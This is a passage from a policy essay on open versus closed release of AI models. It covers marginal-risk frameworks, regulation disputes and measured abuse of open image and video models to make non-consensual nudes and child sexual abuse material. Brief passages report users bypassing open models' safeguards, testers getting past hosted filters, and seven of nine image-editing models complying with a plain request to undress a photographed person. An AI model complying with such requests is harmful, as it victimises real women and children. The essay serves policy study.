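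Seger and colleagues draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about when publishing a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, how many more people will work on defences, and how well the fixes work and how quickly they spread. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more, because a patch often solves the problem completely and reaches users automatically. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI models will help defenders less as the models grow more capable, because fixes are partial and old copies stay in use. Fake nudes fit the same pattern, because even if a detector shows that a picture is false, the victim's classmates have still seen it.

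They suggest several ways to get some of the benefits of open release without giving everybody the weights.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer offers increasingly powerful versions through its own service and studies how people use each one | Useful applications have to wait, and rivals may win the customers |
| Gated download | Selected researchers or firms receive the weights | One leak can end the restriction |
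| Research interface | Researchers use the model on the developer's servers, with more freedom to fine-tune it than ordinary customers | The developer decides what they can study |
| Outside audits | Independent testers look for dangerous behaviour before release | The developer may choose friendly testers |
| Safety bounties | The developer rewards members of the public who report new faults | OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions but seemed to reveal little that was new |

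Leaks are a serious problem for gated downloads. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but a week later they had spread across the internet, much as had happened with Stable Diffusion. Seger and colleagues recommend checking recipients and marking each copy with its own fingerprint. They also admit that interpretability research needs nearly complete access to a model, so research on why image models copy their training pictures would be harder under most of these arrangements.

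Staged release can also test whether people would misuse an open version. Seger and colleagues argue that if a developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, this is a strong sign that they would, since they could remove those safeguards from an open version.

They recommend that developers and governments accept that some models will be too risky to publish at first, assess each model's risks before release, including what others could turn it into by fine-tuning, and consider alternatives to open release. They also recommend that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities agree on which parts of a model are safe to release, and that governments enforce the rules when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that companies "might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage".

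### Anthropic's position

Anthropic came under that suspicion in July 2026, when it did not sign the technology companies' letter in support of open weights. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war and repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open models may be more dangerous in this respect because developers can hardly safeguard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reduce this risk, because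 legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would show whether open models are riskier. They would have to apply worldwide, including in China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

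The July letter's signatories argue that broad access to AI helps defenders. Amodei wrote that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a strong example for biology, but it does not settle the question for hacking, where Hugging Face had just used open models to investigate an attack.

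In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that an independent body test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again listed testing and auditing among his principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that proposal also includes government power to block unsafe models.

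None of these risks involves sexual images of real people, and an image model small enough to run on a gaming PC is unlikely to reach a compute threshold meant for the most advanced systems. A government could probably adopt all of Amodei's proposals without restricting any open image model now in use.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics say closed developers like Anthropic want safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI and Google have the same interest, though they signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's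 lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on.

Sacks called the strategy "regulatory capture", in which a company persuades the government to adopt rules that only it can easily follow. In August, replying to Amodei's post defending Anthropic's approach to regulation, he added that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and would create long queues of models awaiting approval. He said that Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026) reports the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* and sides with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

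Amodei admitted in the July post that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". In his August post, a reply to the investor Gavin Baker's criticism of Anthropic, he wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much compute, but said open models solve only part of that problem because they need compute too.

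The exemptions are a good answer for small companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also supports basing testing on a model's capability, but says AI companies should not set the threshold alone (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*).

The exemptions are less help to a large developer that wants to publish a powerful model. Anthropic can pass a test with its filters and monitoring in place and change them later if they fail. If the testers followed Seger and colleagues' advice, an open developer would have to show that its model stayed safe after strangers had fine-tuned it. The same test could block the strongest open models but allow equally capable hosted ones. Alexander noticed a similar gap in Anthropic's statement, which supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.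 Anthropic would gain from such restrictions, but they could still be right if the danger is real.

Casper and colleagues had no models to sell, and they blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI. They also rejected the idea that a few trusted companies, led by people like Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, should control the most powerful AI. But they thought copying would probably add a few more companies to the group in control, leave the public with no more say, and make the technology less secure.

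## The views that openness is the wrong test

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge openness itself, as much of the argument for and against open release does. One group holds that the danger of a release depends on what it adds to the tools people already have, so publishing weights may matter a great deal for fake nudes and very little for some kinds of hacking. Another group, more interested in power than in misuse, thinks publishing weights leaves the most important resources in the same few hands.

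### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk, or added harm, into a six-step procedure. They borrowed the method from computer security, where engineers list who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. Most of the 25 authors are academics, but some work for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

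Suppose a pupil has a few photographs of a classmate from social media and wants a fake nude of her. The six steps work like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Kapoor and colleagues name individuals, and groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual pictures of people they know as well as of celebrities. The pupil has no money, no training and a free evening.
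2. Establish how large the risk was without open models. People had long made such pictures in Photoshop, and face-swapping programs later became popular. One Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. Examine the defences that already existed. Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit service, StopNCII, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Both act only after someone has shared the picture.
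4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. Users can fine-tune an open model on one particular person, and once they publish the result, people without skill can use it much more easily than Photoshop. A hosted model's developer can refuse such requests, whereas users easily get round an open model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues also cite real cases from 2023, including fake nudes of teenage girls in a Spanish town.
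5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a MacBook or even an iPhone, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues think that a crackdown on models tailored to make these pictures is feasible and justified. New laws may achieve less, because people can share the pictures through anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones. If large platforms moderate well, abusers can move to small ones.

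For digitally altered intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present" and that plausible defences seem hard. The conclusion is sound, but the comparison with Photoshop makes it look stronger than it is, because the Telegram bot of 2020 was also easy to use. Compared with the bot, open models probably add less in ease of use and more in realism and the variety of scenes they can produce.

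Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same procedure to programs that search software for security flaws. Hackers already had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for it. Defenders could use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Hosting the models instead would not have helped much, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker from an engineer asking about the same code. The researchers therefore judged the marginal risk to be low, even though developers can't recall an open language model any more than an open image model.

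Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete study may still be right. Only a study of computer-generated CSAM covered every step. A study of biological weapons, for example, showed that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but did not compare this with what a search engine finds. Two later studies found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet. Kapoor and colleagues criticized the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues because it named no particular attackers and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to an attack.

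These findings can go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. After that warning, Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders needed to be re-examined. Mythos is a hosted model, however, so its case does not show that open release adds to the danger.

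### The US government's version

The US government adopted marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the result of the consultation to which Stability AI had sent its comments. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open models pose more of it than hosted models of the same class.
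- These models pose more of it than other technologies, such as search engines, and than smaller AI models.
- Future open models would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

The third condition matters mainly for decisions to restrict weights, since no government can recall the old ones.

Image models did not fit the study's terms. Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, and NTIA set its threshold at 10 billion. No open image generator was that large when NTIA published its findings in July 2024, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had only 860 million weights. NTIA considered image models anyway and found that open ones increased the marginal risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both hosted models and older technology, mainly because people could produce the images fast enough and in large enough numbers to overwhelm moderators and the police.

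NTIA also warned that size is a poor guide to what a model can do, and later image models support this. FLUX.2 dev is above the size threshold, but the newer FLUX 3 Image Klein is below it.

Despite its finding on sexual images, NTIA advised against restricting open weights. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on large models or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. NTIA also wanted officials to measure what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in the best hosted models and in open ones. Restrictions work best during that interval, which for fake nudes had ended in 2022.

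President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration has also declined to restrict open weights. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary programme under which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times reports that on 4 August the White House told companies the programme would leave out open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exclusion applies "at least for now".

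The programme partly follows NTIA's advice, because tests of the best hosted models give early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before developers published their weights, and the August programme does not require that. By November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restrictions (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). They were concerned about dependence on China, which a marginal-risk test for misuse would not measure.

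### Choosing the baseline

The marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers suggested comparing it with either closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Compared with Photoshop, a new open image model makes fake nudes much easier to produce. It also adds a lot of risk compared with a hosted model that has good filters, but less compared with one that has poor filters. NTIA notes that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. Compared with Stable Diffusion, which people already have on their own computers, the new model may add only some realism.

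NTIA's third condition uses the last of these baselines. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether a ban would achieve anything, but it lets every developer justify a release by pointing to the previous one. Suppose a convincing fake takes ten hours to make and each new model or tool cuts the time by a fifth. A reviewer who assesses them one by one would see only modest improvements, but after ten of them the time would be 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or a little over one hour.

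A fixed baseline, such as what a beginner could do in July 2022, would capture the whole change since then, but it would also attribute to the tenth developer what the first nine did. A reviewer could use the fixed baseline to judge how serious the problem has become and the moving baseline to judge how much blocking the next release would help. NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but its three conditions do not include the accumulated harm.

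Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their procedure. It does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or against the harm of not releasing, so it cannot be used to decide whether a developer should publish. It does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also cannot make image developers, social networks and sites like Civitai cooperate, even when it shows that they need to.

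### Degrees of release and ease of use

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, objects to dividing models into open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (programming interface), downloadable, and fully open. Google's Imagen was at the closed end in May 2022. DALL·E 2 went from staged to hosted access the same year, and FLUX.2 dev is downloadable. Fully open models, which are uncommon, come with their training data and code as well as their weights.

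Solaiman describes a tension in choosing how openly to release a model: more closed releases concentrate power, while more open ones make risks harder to mitigate. Solaiman's scale from closed to open release includes more than two options, but it is not a guide to which one developers should choose. Two downloadable models can also differ greatly in safety if only one developer removed pornography from the training data.

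In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and her co-authors argue that even a graded scale leaves out much of what determines a model's effects. They distinguish release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which also depends on whether people can use it. Access has three aspects: resourcing, usability and utility. Roughly, these are whether people can afford to run the model, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether it does what they need.

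In Stable Diffusion's first week, volunteers' additions let far more people use the model without any change to its weights. Similarly, a hosted app that anyone can open on a phone may reach more people than a downloadable model that needs an expensive chip.

This makes the problem of small steps worse, because makers of interfaces, adapters and apps can all increase access without anyone publishing a new base model. A government that reviews only base models will miss these changes. NTIA mentions "nudifying" apps built on open models, which customers can use without ever handling the weights. The base model's developer would have had to foresee such apps to include them in its assessment. However, the authorities can close an app's service, which they cannot do with a model file on a home computer.

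### What published weights leave closed

Marginal risk is about misuse and has little to do with the claim that open weights take power away from large developers. *Open (for Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) disputes that claim. It found that companies use "open" in confusing ways, often more as marketing than as a technical description, and borrow the reputation of open-source software. Anyone with a laptop can usually rebuild an ordinary program from its source code. Someone with the weights of an AI model can run and adapt it, but building the next one from scratch takes resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

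Those resources include data, labour, chips and distribution. Users cannot tell from the weights which pictures went into the training, so they can correct a bias with new examples but may be unable to trace its cause. Developers need people to label data, rate outputs and moderate content, and publishing the weights does not give others that workforce. Training needs chips, which large companies buy on a scale that universities cannot match. Developers also need a way to reach users, and the biggest firms already have popular apps and cloud services.

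Widder and colleagues add that large firms can profit from outsiders' work on open projects. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, free software libraries that engineers commonly use to build AI models. Engineers who learn these tools become easier for those companies to hire, and the improvements they contribute fit the companies' own systems. NTIA says a company that releases an open model early could likewise win wide adoption, push out competitors, get free development work and sell licences later. It warned that open weights could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff.

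The evidence from image models supports only part of this. Stability AI had many outside developers but still lost staff and the confidence of its investors. Free outside work seems to help most when a company has something else to sell. Nvidia sells chips, and open models spread demand for them beyond a handful of leading developers, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains.

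Training an image model was also less expensive than the argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. At the same prices, training the first version of Stable Diffusion would have cost about $270,000. Staff, data and failed experiments would have added to that, but a medium-sized company could have afforded it.

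In 2024 Nature published a later version of the argument, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. In it, Widder and colleagues criticise both sides of the policy debate, writing that powerful actors promote open AI as good for innovation and democracy or attack it as a danger to safety. The companies made both kinds of argument in July 2026.

### What smaller users gain

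Widder and colleagues argue that openness does not decide who holds power, so they need to explain why so many small users want it. They accept that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but deny that this alone makes the AI industry competitive. Kapoor and colleagues cite them and largely agree that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that sell computing. But they think open models can increase competition in the markets for products built on them, and let more people decide what a model should be allowed to do. For example, a photographer who runs an open model at home can make that decision without owning any part of a data centre.

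Businesses see similar advantages. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November 2026 on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. All three chose among language models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and found Chinese open models competitive. Anysphere built its own coding model on one.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes part of the low cost to competition between hosts of the same model, but it also attributes part of China's success in open models to state subsidies. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the economic benefits of openness were largely undocumented and that users might simply be choosing better models.

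Anysphere's later history better supports Widder and colleagues' view. SpaceX, a much larger company, has bought Anysphere and, with it, a product built on free weights. Even so, the free weights had helped a small company build a product that a much larger one wanted to buy.

Small users also depend on someone with enough chips to publish the next model. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers cannot plan around them. It proposes protecting leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent tests. Image users have the same problem. Anyone who downloaded Ideogram 4.0 in June 2026 can keep using it, but cannot download version 4.5 unless Ideogram decides to publish it.

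## How much abuse open image models have caused

Nobody knows how many abusive pictures people have made with open image models. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer, and researchers cannot search for most of the pictures without breaking the law or adding to the victims' distress. Researchers have instead used counts such as the number of downloadable models that depict real people, requests typed into a website, and reports to child-protection charities. Most of these counts do not identify the model that produced a picture. This makes marginal risk harder to estimate, because people would have made some of the pictures with other tools.

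### The surge after Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues published their history of the problem in December 2025 and have since revised it. The colleagues include Stephen Casper and Rui-Jie Yew, who co-wrote the 2022 essay against Stable Diffusion, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which has argued for open release since 2021.

In 2022, OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 behind filters on its own servers. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people on a large scale. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion, an open model from the same year, on pictures from LAION-5B, a web collection that contained pornography and, as a researcher found in December 2023, CSAM. The company tested the model with early users but did not report checking whether it could make fake nudes.

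At first, abusers mostly depicted celebrities, but personalisation soon let them target private individuals too. Other people built nudifiers, apps that turn an ordinary clothed photograph into a fake nude in minutes. ActiveFence, an online-safety firm, estimated that the number of discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, which studies online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

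Both figures describe demand for fake nudes from any source, whether the provider used Stable Diffusion or older software. ActiveFence's percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of threads it started from. Kamachee and colleagues date the rise of nudifying tools to about 2017 and attribute it partly to online communities that released open software for the purpose. The timing supports the view that Stable Diffusion made an existing trade grow much faster, but it does not show how fast the trade would have grown without it.

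### Adapters of real people

Adapters are more direct evidence, because nobody could have used one for Stable Diffusion at home if Stability AI had not released the weights. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models for generating images of real people that anyone could download from Civitai and Hugging Face.

The researchers first counted models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, which uploaders attach to models of particular people. They found 34,439, of which 80 percent also had a LoRA tag. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,100 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

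A few people made a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded models, about half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Tips to the makers totaled only about $1,500, so few of them can have done it for the tips.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 of the more heavily used variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux.

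| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Depict a real person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Openly sexual by name | 411 (3.7%) | 208 (4.8%) |
| Both | 127 | 130 |

Women were the subjects of 96 percent of the models of real people, and the researchers found no sign that any of the women had consented. Hawkins and colleagues found a jump in new celebrity models in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month, and 44 percent of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted a real person. Flux was better than earlier open models and easy to adapt. Some uploaders said 20 photographs were enough, and an online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory.

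Few uploaders said they had made a model for pornography. Only 77 of the 34,439 celebrity models carried the tag "nude", though 14.5 percent carried "sexy". Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so uploaders had reason not to state a sexual purpose. The sex of the people depicted is stronger evidence of what users wanted. Of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one a man, and two mixed groups. If most users had wanted harmless pictures of famous people, the list would probably include far more men.

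Hawkins and colleagues did not count pictures made with the models, and for ethical reasons they generated none themselves. One download might be used to make thousands of fake nudes, a poster of a singer, or nothing. The count also leaves out adapters that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups, which probably include most of those depicting classmates and former partners.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and users then copied over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The Oxford figures predate the ban. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for seven terms that abusers often use and got over 29,000 results. Some of the terms are as broad as "realistic", so the total includes many models unrelated to abuse.

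### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues then asked whether the same thing was happening with video. On 8 October 2025 they listed the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave ten families of open models. They looked at more than 50 websites, chat servers and forums, but few let them count results by model, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three of them sexual), Civitai, and an archive of models copied from Civitai.

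For each family they counted the search results for its name and worked out its share of the sexual results and of the rest.

| Model family | Reddit: other / sexual | Models on Civitai and archive: other / sexual | Videos on Civitai: other / sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
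| LTX-Video | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |
| Six others together | 41% / 8% | 24% / 9% | under 0.1% / under 0.1% |

Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86 percent of the sexual results on Reddit but only 40 percent of the others. The contrast is much less striking for videos on Civitai. Wan accounts for a very large share of both the sexual videos and the rest, so the site's users seem to prefer it for everything.

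Kamachee and colleagues also name HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video among the models that people use disproportionately for sexual content, though each model's share of the sexual results exceeds its share of the other results on only one of the three measures. There is good evidence that a few models dominate, but much weaker evidence about which models draw a disproportionate amount of sexual use.

The study also uses all sexual content as a proxy for NCII, because looking for NCII itself would have been unethical and often illegal. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is imperfect because some AI pornography is cartoons, but they looked at videos from the ten families and saw no sign that any family specialised in cartoons.

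A more serious problem is that a realistic video may not depict a real person. If the share that does differs between models, ranking them by sexual content is a poor way to rank them by abuse. The Oxford figures suggest that it does differ, even between two open models with similar shares of sexual variants. About 31 percent of the openly sexual Stable Diffusion variants also depicted a real person, compared with about 63 percent of the Flux ones. Most of those people were performers in adult films, and many uploaders hid their purpose, so the percentages are rough, but they still show a twofold difference.

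### What people asked an image editor to do

In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), which recorded what people tried to make on Hugging Face's Spaces. Spaces are free demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Most run models that anyone can download, but the user never handles the weights.

The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent had code that checked the finished picture, and none had code that checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. Because this method could miss protections built into a model's weights, the researchers also tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They asked each model once, in plain words, to undress a person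 in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so. Although this test was small, an abuser needs only one model that works.

For the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces and logged the requests people submitted over one week. The Spaces generated no images and returned an error message to every user. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. The researchers sorted these with an AI model and checked a sample by hand.

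- 73 percent were sexual, which is about 790 requests.
- 83 percent of the sexual requests asked the editor to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95 percent of those people were women.
- 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- 3.6 percent of the requests involved a recognisable person.

The last figure is very different from the Oxford study's findings about film stars and singers. Making an adapter takes a couple of dozen photographs and some effort, and other people will download it only if they know the person's face. An image editor needs only one photograph. The change from adapters to editors has probably moved much of the abuse from famous women to women the abuser knows, although Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people.

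It is doubtful that 73 percent is a lower bound, though the researchers consider it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as nudifiers. People who want to remove a background can choose from many working services, while people refused by other services have more reason to try an unfamiliar one. Someone who got an error message could also reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as another request. To protect privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or IP addresses, so the 1,081 requests could have come from far fewer people. The study is good evidence that many people who use such Spaces want NCII, but not that three-quarters of all image editing on Hugging Face is sexual.

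Hugging Face received the findings before publication. Bouchaud and Semenzin included some of its feedback without saying which parts of the study the company had disputed. They say they do not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the pictures. The company's rules forbid sexual content depicting people without their consent. Unlike the model's developer, it could also shut down an abusive Space, because Spaces run on its machines.

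### Reports to child-protection organisations

The most widely quoted figures come from two organisations that receive reports of CSAM, and their totals are easy to misread. One is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the American service where online companies and the public report suspected abuse. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

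Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and comparing the files with a database of known abuse pictures. All 380,000 of its reports in the first half of 2025 concerned known pictures of real victims, and none involved AI-generated material. Most of the apparent surge in reports therefore came from Amazon checking its training data for old pictures.

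NCMEC divides most of the rest by what the reporting company saw:

| Type of report in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Use of AI to alter or engage with an existing CSAM file, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Attempt to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | over 12,000 |
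| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Even these figures are a poor measure of how much open models are abused. A company can report an attempt to generate CSAM only if it happens on the company's service. Someone who uses an open model offline is counted only after sharing an image or getting caught. The reports therefore mostly reflect abuse on hosted services, and a service that looks harder for abuse will report more of it. NCMEC's staff also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, whereas the companies had marked only about 11,000.

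Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirm that material is illegal before counting it, so the IWF's totals are much smaller and more reliable. However, they depend heavily on the unit counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain many pictures, and gives 491 with realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts individual pictures and videos and gives 8,029 for 2025, an increase of only 14 percent.

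The increase in 2025 came entirely from video. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that the charity found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. If the 2025 total of 8,029 was 14 percent above the previous year's, the 2024 total was about 7,040, nearly all still pictures. Still pictures must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, to about 4,590, even though the overall total was a record.

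The totals rose again in 2026, with IWF (2026) announcing in October that it had found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, including some of children under two. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, gives the number as 6,310. A single offender can raise such totals considerably, because some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child (IWF, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*).

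AI material remains a small part of the charity's work. Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent, so about one in 640 contained realistic AI material. The true proportion may be higher, since analysts may mistake the most convincing AI pictures for real photographs. The charity also counts only what people put online, and many offenders may never share what they make.

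A third count comes from Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can ask for help with sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least one picture was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal imagery. The fake category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children could first mark a picture as fake in 2025, so some of the rise may reflect children learning that the option exists.

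Surveys avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone making a report. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced one. Even if these figures are several times too high, the number of pupils affected would be far larger than any official count. But neither the surveys nor the reports show which tools were used to make the pictures.

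### Grok and other hosted models

DALL·E 2's record suggests that a careful company can prevent most of this abuse on its own service. Elon Musk's company xAI has the same control over its chatbot, Grok, but deliberately let the video version produce sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues included that version for comparison when they collected their Reddit data in November 2025. It accounted for 12.7 percent of the sexual results, but this was only 0.58 times its share of the other results. The ratio was 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion.

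That comparison was out of date within weeks, because in late December 2025 people on the social network X began using Grok's image editor to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis in which Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) gives a lower estimate of the hourly peak, 6,700.

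Both estimates describe the worst hour, so multiplying them up to a day or a month would overstate the total. "Sexualised" is also a broader term than "nude". Even so, at its peak rate Grok would have taken only about 13 hours to match the Telegram bot, which had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Grok users already had the photographs and the editor in the same app, so they did not need a graphics card, an adapter or a separate website.

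X limited Grok's image editor in January, after the outcry. The Independent reports that the company promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes and to block similar images in countries where they are illegal. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the changes but continued its investigation. Hosted filters can fail even when a company intends them to work, and testers were still getting past some of them in autumn 2026.

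The scandal weakens any argument that keeping the weights private is enough to prevent abuse. It also supports part of the case against open release, because once the company decided to act, it could change what every user could do. Stability AI could not have done the same to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

### Face-swap and nudifier apps

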